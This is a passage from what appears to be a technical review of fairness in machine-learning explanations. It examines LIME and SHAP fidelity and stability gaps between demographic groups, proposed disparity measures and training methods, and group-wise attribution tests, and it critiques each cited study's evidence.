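Each artificial dataset had 20,000 people split into two groups, with two features and a yes/no outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network, with and without the group as an input, and explained both with LIME. The table shows the neural network's fidelity gap in decisions, in percentage points, under the most severe version of each of three faults.

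| Fault | Group is an input | Group is not an input |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Covariate shift | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Concept shift | 5.9 | 27.6 |

The fourth fault was a missing feature. The gap reached 1.6 points when the network had only one of the two features, compared with 0.1 when it had both. Logistic regression had smaller gaps, at 2.2 points under covariate shift and less than 0.6 under the strongest concept shift.

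The small-sample test with equal groups and the covariate-shift test with nothing missing appear to generate their data in the same way. Yet when the group was an input, the network's gap was 1.1 points in the first and 0.2 in the second. Chance or details of the training can therefore produce differences of about a point, so the smallest of these figures mean little. Only covariate shift and concept shift clearly produced larger differences.

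### Why a straight line fits one group worse

LIME's straight line is less accurate where the model's rule bends. Suppose a bank's score rises steadily with the length of a man's credit history, but jumps after five years for a woman. The table compares these scores with the best straight line for each sex, fitted with equal weight on every row.

| Years of history | Men: score | Men: line | Women: score | Women: line |
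|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more, the line matches the model's decision for every man. But it predicts a refusal for a woman with six years of history, whom the model approves. LIME treats the sexes identically here, and the gap comes entirely from the shape of the model's rule.

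The concept-shift simulation has a similar cause. Call the two features $L$ and $C$. In the strongest version, a positive outcome is likely when the following index is positive:

$$\text{group 1: } 0.5C + 0.5L - 0.2, \qquad \text{group 0: } 0.5C - 1.5L - 0.2$$

A higher $L$ therefore helps one group and hurts the other three times as strongly. A network that doesn't receive the group can largely infer it, because $L - 0.3C$ averages 0.7 in group 1 and zero in group 0. But its rule then has to change sharply between the two groups. When LIME changes $L$ but not $C$, the network may switch to the other group's rule, and LIME's straight line has to average over both. This is probably why the gap reached 27.6 points.

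If the group is an input, the network no longer has to infer it from the other features, and LIME can give the group its own coefficient. A single linear model still can't give $L$ a different slope for each group, which may explain the remaining 5.9 points. Logistic regression can't learn two slopes either, so it is easy to imitate but wrong about at least one group.

Under covariate shift, including group membership widened the gap instead. Group membership added no information about the outcome beyond what $L$ and $C$ provided. The training data contained no members of group 0 with low values of $L$, so a network that received group membership had to extrapolate to that combination. A network without it could apply what it had learned from group 1. Giving a model the protected attribute therefore seems to narrow the gap when the attribute changes how other features relate to the outcome,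 and to widen it when the attribute adds no information but can still mislead the model.

This rule did not hold on the Adult census data. Mhasawade and colleagues found some evidence that working hours relate to income differently for women and men, which is a concept shift. But leaving out sex as an input narrowed the network's gap from 7.8 points to 6.7. Leaving out nationality also narrowed the gap, from 8.3 points to 7.0, although the simulation suggested it would widen.

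One reason may be that real data contain several faults at once. The networks were about 13 points more accurate for women than for men on the Adult dataset, whereas accuracy in the simulations was nearly equal between groups. The measured gaps also seem unstable. Two experiments trained logistic regressions on equal numbers of women and men, but the gaps were 1.1 to 1.4 points in one and 4.6 to 6.3 in the other. The simulations show what can cause a gap, but they don't reliably show how a particular bank should fix one.

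### Is the explanation method to blame?

Dhaini and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation method from that of the data by using paired "he" and "she" sentences. The 1,610 pairs are balanced, so only the gendered words distinguish the genders. One task was to identify the gender in the whole sentence, and another the gender of the subject. They also used the COMPAS records and 1,675 sentence pairs about stereotypes.

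They trained each of their five models (TinyBERT, BERT, FairBERTa, RoBERTa and GPT-2) five times. Their seven measures were:

- **Comprehensiveness:** how much the model's confidence falls when the most important words are removed.
- **Sufficiency:** how much it falls when only those words remain.
- **Soft versions of both:** the same comparisons, but with each word partly masked according to its attribution.
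- **Gini index:** how concentrated the attributions are on a few words.
- **Sparsity:** the share of words with an attribution of at least 0.1.
- **Sensitivity:** the largest change in the explanation after a slight change in the input.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which LIME's or SHAP's results differed significantly by gender. The first pair of columns covers 50 runs per method, and the others cover 25.

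| Measure | Gender pairs: LIME | Gender pairs: SHAP | Stereotypes: LIME | Stereotypes: SHAP | COMPAS: LIME | COMPAS: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 98 | 98 | 80 | 96 | 68 | 60 |
| Sufficiency | 86 | 84 | 88 | 100 | 48 | 60 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 100 | 96 | 24 | 16 | 28 | 24 |
| Soft sufficiency | 100 | 98 | 24 | 4 | 40 | 28 |
| Gini index | 88 | 88 | 68 | 88 | 68 | 76 |
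| Sparsity | 78 | 86 | 56 | 68 | 32 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 92 | 92 | 56 | 64 | 52 | 60 |

Many of the differences were large. When the task was to identify the gender in the whole sentence, LIME's average difference in comprehensiveness was 0.6 to 2.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. On COMPAS it was 0.1 to 0.5. These averages include only the significant runs, so they overstate the typical difference.

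Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models such as RoBERTa might reduce disparities, but RoBERTa's low figures on COMPAS seem to have a different cause. Its true positive rate there was zero and its true negative rate was 100%, so it seems to have given every defendant the same prediction, which would leave little room for errors in the explanations.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights, using only the gender pairs, to rule out bias from earlier training. Significant differences still appeared in 83% of LIME's results and 89% of SHAP's. They conclude that biased data can't be the only cause and that the explanation methods can contribute.

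The first conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. Even with balanced data, a network can learn a lopsided rule, such as "answer female if the sentence contains 'she' or 'her', and otherwise answer male". This rule is equally accurate for both genders. But removing "she" changes the answer and removing "he" doesn't, so even a perfect explanation would score higher on comprehensiveness for female sentences.

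Female sentences generally had higher soft comprehensiveness and male sentences higher soft sufficiency. Both results mean that masking words reduced the model's confidence more for female sentences, as we would expect if the networks predicted "male" by default.

The direction of the difference could also change when the same model was retrained. On the soft measures for GPT-2, when the task was to identify the subject's gender, LIME's average difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, but it varied between the five runs with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the runs can't all have favoured the same gender. This would happen if the network learned a different default by chance each time it was trained, but not if LIME had a fixed bias.

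Scoring random attributions in the same way would be a useful control. If they produced the same gender gap, the gap would come from the model or the measure.

### Measuring unequal stability

Recent remedies start by turning the gap into a number that training can reduce. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, propose Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. They average each person's LIME and SHAP attributions, then add a little noise to the person's features and replace some of them with typical values. If $\Delta(x)$ is the average total change in the attributions, then

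$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}, \qquad \text{GESD} = |\bar S_{\text{women}} - \bar S_{\text{men}}|$$

Here $S(x)$ is the stability of one person's explanation, and each $\bar S$ is a group's average stability. For example, if the changes move every woman's attributions by a total of 0.25 and every man's by 0.10, their stabilities are 0.80 and 0.91, and GESD is 0.11.

The stability measure doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions, so explanations for a group with larger attributions may look less stable even if the relative changes are the same. Replacing a feature with a typical value also alters the input more for someone whose value is unusual, which could worsen the scores for a minority whose circumstances differ from the average.

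Combining the two methods also has mixed results. On reoffending data, stability differed significantly between groups under LIME but not under SHAP, for both a neural network and a logistic regression. With the combined explanation, the difference was significant for the network (p = 0.002) but not for the regression (p = 0.27), so averaging can hide a difference that appears under one method.

Popoola and Sheppard used this measure to build a training method called FEU (Fairness-Explainability-Utility). A genetic algorithm tries many combinations of learning rate, training length and decision threshold to find neural networks with a low GESD, a low demographic parity gap and a high AUROC. They compared FEU with several methods for making predictions fairer, including reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome in the training data.

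| Dataset | GESD: FEU | GESD: reweighing | AUROC: FEU | AUROC: reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Students, mathematics | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Reoffending | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Reweighing matched or beat FEU on GESD for every dataset, although it has no step for equalising explanations. This is probably because it used logistic regression, a simpler model. FEU usually predicted better, but its search evaluated candidate networks on test data, which may make its results look better than they should.

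### Combinations of race, sex and age

A measure that compares women with men can miss poor explanations for subgroups such as Black women. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) extends the idea to combinations of categories with a measure called Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity. It first puts LIME and SHAP attributions on a common scale, which removes the problem with size. It also averages stability separately for each true outcome, so that a difference in outcomes isn't mistaken for a difference in explanations.

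Averages for small subgroups are noisy, so MESD moves each subgroup's average towards the average for everyone with the same outcome. For a subgroup of $n$ people, the subgroup's own average gets a weight of $n/(n+\lambda)$ and the wider average gets the rest, where the analyst chooses $\lambda$. If a subgroup of 25 people has an average stability of 0.65, the wider average is 0.75 and $\lambda$ is 25, the adjusted figure is 0.70. This reduces false alarms, but it also shrinks real gaps, especially for the smallest subgroups.

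The final step compares every pair of subgroups:

$$\text{MESD} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|S_i - S_j|, \qquad w_{ij} \propto \max(R_{ij} - \tau,\, 0), \qquad R_{ij} = 1 - \min(S_i, S_j)$$

$S_i$ is a subgroup's adjusted stability, $R_{ij}$ is the instability of the worse subgroup in the pair, and $\tau$ is a cutoff meant to leave only the worst pairs.

As printed, the formula can miss the least stable subgroup. With four subgroups, three of the six pairs include that subgroup, so they tie for the highest $R_{ij}$. If the analyst sets the cutoff to select the worst 20% of pairs, the cutoff equals the tied value. No pair exceeds it, so MESD is zero no matter how unstable that subgroup is. The published values are above zero, so the software presumably selected a larger share of pairs or used a slightly different rule.

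Popoola and Sheppard used MESD in a similar search for better networks. On the reoffending data, the stability of explanations for the least stable of four subgroups rose from 0.73 under an ordinary network to 0.89, while the score for the most stable rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Explanations therefore improved for all four subgroups and became more equal between them. The tradeoff was a fall in F1, a measure of accuracy, from 0.988 to 0.937.

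The average results are less convincing. Over five splits of the reoffending data, the ordinary network's MESD was 0.0156 with a standard deviation of 0.0293. MESD can't be negative, so most of that average must have come from a single split. On Adult, the search reduced MESD from 0.0012 to 0.0006, but stability runs from 0 to 1, so the gap was already very small.

### Training on the words people mark

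In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) studied hate speech detection using 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that justify each label. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how well its attributions picked out the marked words. They grouped posts by the people targeted, such as women or refugees. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group average scores.

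Their training method minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{rationale}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{group}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises failing to predict the marked words. $L_{\text{group}}$ is the error of a second model trained to identify the targeted group from the first model's internal representation. Because this term has a minus sign, training favours representations that make the group harder to identify.

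| Training | Macro-F1 | Average SHAP score | SHAP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Labels and marked words | 0.732 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| Labels and hiding the group | 0.735 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.739 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

Training on marked words raised the average score but barely narrowed the gap. Hiding the group did most of the narrowing. Doubling the weight given to hiding the group narrowed the gap a little further, but macro-F1, which averages performance across the three labels, fell to 0.733.

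The original SHAP gaps between groups may have been partly noise. They were not significant at the 5% level even for the ordinary models (p = 0.10 for BERT and 0.07 for RoBERTa). The gaps were clearly significant with Integrated Gradients, the other method tested, but the paper's figures for that method are not fully consistent. It gives BERT's gap as 0.08, although the best and worst groups scored 0.58 and 0.47, a difference of 0.11.

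The scores also measure agreement with people, not fidelity to the model. If a classifier flags a post because it mentions refugees, a faithful explanation should highlight that word even if nobody marked it. An explanation that instead highlighted an insult people had marked would score better but hide the fault. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. Their method may still have made the classifiers rely on better evidence, but the scores can't confirm that.

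### What does equalising achieve?

The case for equal explanations is strongest when people use them to catch errors. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a system that misdiagnoses a woman and a man with identical symptoms. The model treats both patients equally, but only the man is harmed. The woman's explanation reveals the mistake, while the man's highlights plausible symptoms, so his doctor trusts the wrong diagnosis.

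Popoola and Sheppard make a broader argument from procedural justice, citing research that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they consider the process fair. They argue that explanations should differ between people but should not be less stable for one group. An applicant normally sees only one explanation, so she wouldn't notice the instability, but it could still harm her. For example, she might spend a year fixing a problem that a trivial change to her application would have removed from the explanation.

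If the target is the gap itself, a bank can close it by making explanations worse. If explanations match the model's decisions for 95% of men and 85% of women, lowering the men's figure to 85% removes the gap without helping any women. A gap in stability is even easier to close, since giving every applicant the same fixed explanation produces a GESD of zero. Mhasawade and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that adds a fairness constraint to LIME's objective. It has the same weakness if the constraint depends only on the difference between groups.

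A bank could also equalise explanations by simplifying the model. Logistic regression had almost no gap under concept shift because it did not capture a real difference between the groups. If long histories mean different things for women and men, a model that does not capture this may be equally easy to explain for both but make worse lending decisions.

Dai and colleagues noted that unequal complexity may simply reflect the model. Suppose a woman and a man each score 0.30 below an approved applicant. His shortfall comes from two facts, worth 0.15 each, and hers from five, worth 0.06 each. If the bank gives everyone two reasons, they explain his whole shortfall but only 40% of hers. Her explanation has to be longer to be as accurate as his. Making the two equally long would hide that more facts lowered her score, which an auditor might well want to know.

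Explanations can also be less stable for one group because the model's score changes more abruptly for that group. In that case, smoothing the explanations would make them less accurate, so the bank should look at the model first.

A minimum standard for every group avoids most of these problems. For example, the bank could require that explanations match the model in at least 95% of cases for women and for men, and publish both figures alongside the gap. The bank would then gain nothing by making the men's explanations worse. Differences in repeatability are the easiest to fix, because the bank can take more samples for the applicants whose explanations vary most, and doing so doesn't make anyone else's explanations worse.

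## What do attributions compared group by group show about a model?

The bank applies one formula to everyone, but women score 0.10 lower than men on average because fewer of them have a long credit history. Averaging SHAP attributions by sex can show or hide this effect, depending on how the analyst averages and which background data the software uses.

### Three averages of the same attributions

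Take the interventional rule, with all the bank's applicants as the background. A short credit history has an attribution of −0.075 for someone with a low income and −0.125 for someone with a high income. Half of each group has a high income, so a short history averages −0.10 and a long one +0.10. Three-quarters of the women have a short history, so the women's average is

$$0.75 \times (-0.10) + 0.25 \times 0.10 = -0.05$$

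The men's shares are reversed, which gives +0.05. Income averages zero for both sexes, so credit history accounts for the whole difference of 0.10.

SHAP's usual bar chart averages the sizes of the attributions and ignores their signs. For credit history, the average is 0.10 for both sexes, so the chart doesn't show the gap. The chart shows a difference between the sexes only for income, which contributes nothing to the gap. The average for income is 0.19 for women and 0.21 for men, because income matters more for people with a long credit history.

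The gap also disappears from the signed averages if the software compares women only with women and men only with men.

| Average attribution | Income, women | Income, men | History, women | History, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, all applicants as background | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Absolute, all applicants as background | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed, own sex as background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

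The last row would be all zeros with any loan formula. Interventional SHAP compares each case with individual reference cases and averages the results. Explaining Anna's score relative to Beth's gives the same attributions as explaining Beth's relative to Anna's, with the signs reversed. When the same women serve as both cases and background, every pair is compared in both directions, so the attributions cancel in the group average. The 0.10 difference between women and men is in the baselines, 0.40 for women and 0.50 for men, which a chart of attributions may leave out.

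This also explains the ±0.05. Half of a woman's comparisons are with other women and average zero, and the other half are with men and average −0.10. If women made up only 10% of applicants, their average would be −0.09 and the men's +0.01. The difference would still be 0.10, so it is better to report the difference than either average alone.

Using a separate background for each group can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none, as the conditional rule did. A woman and a man who both have a high income and a long history each score 0.80. When each is compared with others of the same sex, her history gets an attribution of +0.19, while his gets +0.06 because long histories are common among men.

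Because the loan model has an interaction between income and credit history, even the way the difference between women's and men's scores is split between these two features can change with the background. If the background is the applicants who score 0.80, credit history contributes −0.125 to the difference and income contributes +0.025. If it is the applicants who score 0.20, they contribute −0.075 and −0.025, and the total is still −0.10. Income gets a share because it affects scores more for people with a long credit history, and more men than women have one.

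All of this concerns scores, and the results for decisions can differ. Credit history contributes nothing to any gap in approvals at a threshold of 0.4, but accounts for the whole gap at 0.6. An auditor investigating refusals should therefore explain the decisions rather than the scores.

### Splitting a gap among the features

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the software's documentation, uses the signed averages. For each feature, it subtracts the men's average attribution from the women's. Each person's attributions add up to their score minus the baseline, so these differences add up to the gap between the women's and men's average scores.

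The tutorial simulates 10,000 loan applicants. Women and men default equally often, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error in the data or the model. It then introduces errors on purpose:

| Error in the data | Women's predicted risk | Features with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as men's | None |
| Women's income under-reported | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Lower | Late payments |
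| Women's defaults under-reported | Same | None |
| Women's defaults under-reported, and the model has a shopping score related to sex | Lower | Shopping score |
| As above, and women's job history under-reported | Same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The shopping score is unrelated to real defaults. The model uses it as a proxy for sex because the training data wrongly show women defaulting less. In the last row, two errors offset each other, so someone who looked only at the average scores would find nothing wrong.

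The tutorial adds sex as an input to distinguish faulty features from faulty default records. The group difference in attributions for the shopping score moves to sex, while the difference for job history stays where it was. The tutorial concludes that the shopping score's difference came from the default records and job history's from the feature. That is right in the simulation, but I wouldn't rely on this test elsewhere, because the difference would also move to sex if women really did default less often. A model given an applicant's sex might also use it to correct for under-reported job histories, and the attribution for sex would then combine the effects of faulty records and faulty features.

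Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, build the gap into Shapley's payoffs. They replace the model's output $f(x)$ with

$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

where $a$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and $p(a)$ is the group's share of the population. In the loan example, this multiplies men's scores by 2 and women's by −2, and the average over everyone is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. With the interventional rule, the resulting attributions are the same as the tutorial's differences for the same output. The formula is useful because it extends to other kinds of gap.

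One of these is conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who share certain characteristics. The auditor must first decide which characteristics are legitimate grounds for a decision. If they include credit history, the loan model's gap is zero, because women and men with the same history have the same average score. If income is the only one, the average gap stays at 0.10.

Begley and colleagues also tested whether a developer could hide the gap. They retrained a model, first trained on the Adult census data, with a penalty on the influence of sex. The contribution of sex to the gap fell to zero, but the two versions gave the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. Marital status and relationship (a person's place in the household, such as husband or wife) now accounted for the part of the gap previously attributed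 to sex. An auditor who checked only the attribution for sex would have thought the problem was solved. The sum of the attributions is harder to disguise because it equals the gap, which the auditor can measure directly.

Training a correction to the original model then nearly removed the gap. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset marital status and the other features. A bank and its lawyers would presumably want to know that the model reached parity partly by using sex in the opposite direction.

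### Different rules give different shares

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide a measure of the model's performance twice. They treat women and men as two players and give each a share, then divide each share among the features. If $v$ is the measure and $\phi$ a group's share, the two shares differ by

$$\phi_{\text{men}} - \phi_{\text{women}} = v(\text{men}) - v(\text{women})$$

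With two groups, the first step gives only the gap between them. The second step shows what each feature contributes for women and for men separately.

They applied this to the Adult data with four features and measured the true positive rate, which is the share of people earning more than $50,000 whom the model correctly identifies. They expressed the rate relative to a random classifier's 50%, so their gap of 0.482 corresponds to about 24 percentage points in favour of men.

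They also replaced Shapley's rule with four others. Equal Surplus gives each feature the value it produces alone and divides the remainder equally. The Solidarity value shares the gains from adding a feature among the whole coalition. The table shows the percentage of the gap each feature accounts for under three of the rules. A negative figure means the feature narrows the gap.

| Feature | Shapley | Equal Surplus | Solidarity |
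|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 89 | 170 | 54 |
| Hours worked | 58 | 45 | 36 |
| Education | 14 | −32 | 17 |
| Marital status | −61 | −83 | −8 |

Age and hours widen the gap under every rule, but education widens it under some rules and narrows it under others. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues settle such conflicts by a majority vote of the five rules. The votes are not independent, though, since one of the rules not shown here is the average of Shapley and Equal Surplus.

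The result for marital status seems to conflict with that of Begley and colleagues, who found on the same census data that it was a major source of the gap. Both results can be right, because one paper explains a gap in average predictions and the other a gap in true positive rates, and the models used different features. A claim that marital status drives the gap needs to specify the gap, the model, and the rule for dividing the gap among features.

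Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that a feature's contribution for each group matters, as well as the difference between groups. If income raises approvals for both sexes but more for men, giving it less weight could narrow the gap but leave everyone worse off. Something similar happened when they equalised the model's error rates. The gap fell to about 2 points, but their figures imply that the true positive rate fell from 84% to 69% for men and rose only from 60% to 66% for women.

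### Guessing the group from the attributions

An average can miss differences in the spread of the attributions or in how they combine. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compare the whole distributions with what they call an equal-treatment test:

1. Train the model on a third of the data, or take one that already exists.
2. Calculate SHAP attributions for another third, and train a second classifier, the inspector, to guess each person's group from them. The inspector doesn't see the attribution for the protected attribute itself.
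3. Measure the inspector's AUROC on the remaining third.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the AUROC is reliably higher, the attributions contain information about the group, and Mougan and colleagues conclude that the model treats the groups unequally.

If a model's attributions are statistically independent of group, its scores have the same distribution in both groups, because each score is the baseline plus the attributions. The groups can also have the same score distribution when their attributions differ, because different attributions can add up to the same score.

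They tested gradient boosting models trained on US census survey data, and used logistic regression for the inspectors. For comparison, they trained other inspectors to predict the group from the score alone. The table shows some pairs of racial groups, with the survey's labels.

| What the model predicts | Groups | AUROC from attributions | AUROC from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
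| Income | White, Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Other, Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian, Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

When people were assigned to groups at random, the AUROC for income was 0.501. In the last three rows, the attributions contain a good deal of information about the group, while the scores contain almost none. For income, education was among the features that contributed most to the difference.

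LIME gave similar results to SHAP on artificial data, but LIME's results were less stable and took much longer to compute. Mougan and colleagues don't report LIME results for the census data. The guarantee about scores doesn't hold for LIME, because its coefficients need not add up to the score.

The word "treatment" is a problem because the loan model fails the test even though it applies one formula to everyone and never sees their sex. An inspector that guesses "man" for everyone with a positive attribution for credit history has an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.625 for one that ranks people by score. Mougan and colleagues motivate their test with blind review of scientific papers, where reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, and the loan formula is blind in the same way.

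A high AUROC for the inspector shows that the groups differ in something the model uses. Ferrara (2026), one of the test's inventors, goes further in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, saying that an inspector that performs better than chance proves that the model treats groups differently. This is too strong unless "treats differently" includes applying the same rule to people whose circumstances differ.

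Comparing attributions by group is still more informative than comparing the groups' data directly. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues included a feature that was related to the group but irrelevant to the outcome. Inspectors given the features raised a false alarm, while the one given only the attributions stayed near 0.5 because the model had learned to ignore that feature.

A low AUROC is weaker evidence, since the inspector may be unable to detect a real difference between the groups. For one gradient boosting model, the AUROC was 0.821 with logistic regression as the inspector and 0.634 with a decision tree. Logistic regression can also miss differences. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that subtracts one yes/no feature from another, where the two features always match in one group and always differ in the other. Each attribution has the same distribution in both groups,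 so comparing features one at a time finds no difference. An inspector that considers both attributions together could identify the group every time, but logistic regression could not, because no weighted sum of the two separates the groups.

### Comparing similar people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, avoid the loan model's false alarm by pairing members of one group with similar members of the other. They then test whether the two sets of SHAP attributions have the same distribution and, if not, look for the features whose attributions differ. They report that, on one artificial dataset and eight real ones, changing the models based on these features made both the attributions and the outcomes more equal, with a slight loss of performance.

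The loan model would pass this test with all applicants as the background, because a woman and a man with the same income and history have identical attributions. But a model that relies on a proxy for sex would also pass if the matching includes the proxy. If a bank deducted points for having attended a women's college, matching graduates of women's colleges with each other would hide the deduction, and there would be hardly any men to match them with.

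Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field, turn the idea into a general definition. Explanations are fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, their distribution does not depend on the group:

$$P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ is the protected attribute and $X_{\text{rel}}$ stands for the relevant features. Whether a model satisfies the definition depends mostly on which features count as relevant. The loan model satisfies it if credit history is relevant and violates it if only income is. People who disagree about whether a bank should use credit history will disagree about the result, however carefully they calculate the attributions.

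### Differences that cancel out

Suppose the bank adds 0.2 to the score of anyone with a savings account, which 75% of the women and 25% of the men have. The average score is now 0.55 for both sexes. Credit history still lowers women's average by 0.10 relative to men's, and savings accounts raise it by the same amount.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure how much of this goes on with a cancellation ratio. If $\Delta_k$ is the group difference in the average attribution of feature $k$, the ratio is

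$$C = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k \Delta_k\right|}{\sum_k |\Delta_k|}$$

The ratio is 0 when all the differences have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as in the savings example. If the bank added only 0.1 for a savings account, the differences would be −0.10 and +0.05, and the ratio would be 0.67.

They studied classifiers that detect skin cancer or glaucoma from images. The last step in these networks is a linear formula, so the gap in output between groups is exactly the sum of the differences in attributions. They compared ordinary fairness training, which penalises gaps in the output, with a version that also penalises differences in the attributions. In the selected models, the cancellation ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83 under ordinary fairness training and between 0.29 and 0.46 with the extra penalty. The gap in error rates also fell by 9% to 39%, and balanced accuracy changed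 by at most 0.4 points.

The fall in the error gap is probably overstated. The study trained 960 models, trying 25 combinations of settings for each version with the extra penalty but only 5 for each version without it. For this comparison, it picked the best results on the test data. Five times as many attempts give a better chance of a good result even if the penalty does nothing. The lower cancellation is less surprising, since the extra penalty targets the differences used to calculate the ratio.

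A high ratio can also arise by chance. Suppose an analyst splits people into two groups at random, and the model uses 100 independent features of similar importance. Small random differences would mostly offset each other, and the ratio would typically be around 0.9. An analyst should therefore check how large the differences are before looking at the ratio. Özbulak and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic, not as a standard of fairness.

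Whether cancellation is a problem depends on the features. If credit history and savings both predict repayment, the bank may be using two sound facts that happen to favour different groups. But in the SHAP tutorial's simulation, both differences came from errors. Women who didn't shop at the relevant store got none of the offsetting benefit, so their scores were too low even though the average gap between the groups was zero.

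### One person, two reference groups

Another approach keeps the person fixed and changes the group that the explanation compares her with. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) do this with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the person. They explain each prediction twice, once for each group, using as the reference case the average group member with the same true outcome as the person. They then rescale the two explanations to the same overall size and measure the distance between them. Their training method, FairX, penalises this distance.

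They interpret a large distance as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on the group. A linear model shows why this doesn't follow. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, the feature's attribution is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the reference group's average. Switching from women to men as the reference changes it by

$$w_j\,(b_j^{\text{women}} - b_j^{\text{men}})$$

before rescaling. The person's own value $x_j$ has dropped out, so the change is the same for everybody. It is the feature's contribution to the gap between the groups, calculated by a longer route.

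SHAP behaves in much the same way on the loan model. Changing the background from men to women raises credit history's attribution by 0.125 for an applicant with a high income and by 0.075 for one with a low income, but doesn't change either applicant's score. The average increase over all applicants is 0.10, the same gap as before.

Popoola and Sheppard tested seven training methods on four datasets. On COMPAS, five methods had the same gap in error rates, 0.023, but the distances between explanations ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. They take this as evidence that equal error rates don't guarantee equal reasoning. But the 0.034 comes from FairX, which trains on that distance measure, and the other four methods fall between 0.163 and 0.193. The size of FairX's improvement is also uncertain, because a COMPAS model with no fairness training scored 0.193 in this comparison and 0.030 in a later experiment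 in the same paper.

Their broader result is more convincing. Across 140 trained models, the gap in error rates between groups explained only about 6% of the variation in the distance between the groups' explanations. Error rates are therefore not enough to tell whether a model relies on different features for different groups.

### Legitimate grounds and causes

None of these comparisons can show whether it is legitimate to base a decision on a feature. Begley and colleagues suggest weighing each feature's contribution to the gap against its contribution to accuracy. In their model of the Adult data, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but also contributed heavily to the gap. This is useful information, but accuracy is measured against records that may be wrong. In the SHAP tutorial's simulation, the shopping score would seem to improve accuracy because it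 helps the model reproduce the faulty default records, so this method would favour a feature that has no connection with repayment.

The comparisons can't identify the cause of a difference either. The tutorial says that in its own example, reported income would account for the gap whether someone had under-reported women's incomes or women really earned less. If the incomes were under-reported, correcting the records would make the model both fairer and more accurate. If women really earned less, there would be no error to correct, and the bank would have to decide how to handle the difference.

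Popoola and Sheppard go further in their survey, arguing that without causal assumptions, no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. This seems right for an auditor who can't see inside the model. With access to the model's formula, the auditor could settle only whether the model uses sex directly.

Given the difference of 0.10 for credit history, the auditor can start by asking the credit bureau how it records joint accounts and asking the bank whether women and men with short credit histories repay equally often.

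## Do explanations help people notice and correct unfair decisions?

Explanations can help people notice that a model uses sex or race, but they rarely make people's own decisions fairer. In some experiments, people who saw explanations decided less fairly than people who saw only the model's predictions.

The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how fair people say a model is (perceived fairness), whether they can tell that a model or a prediction is biased (detection), and how fair their final decisions are after seeing the model's advice. A loan officer might realise that credit history is acting as a proxy for sex, rate the bank's model as unfair, and still refuse the same women as before.

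### Bias through sex and bias through a college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people recruited online to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications were for real loans from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers added either a sex or a university to each one. They assigned sex so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, then trained logistic regressions on this data. One model used sex directly, and the other used the university, which revealed an applicant's sex if it was a women's college.

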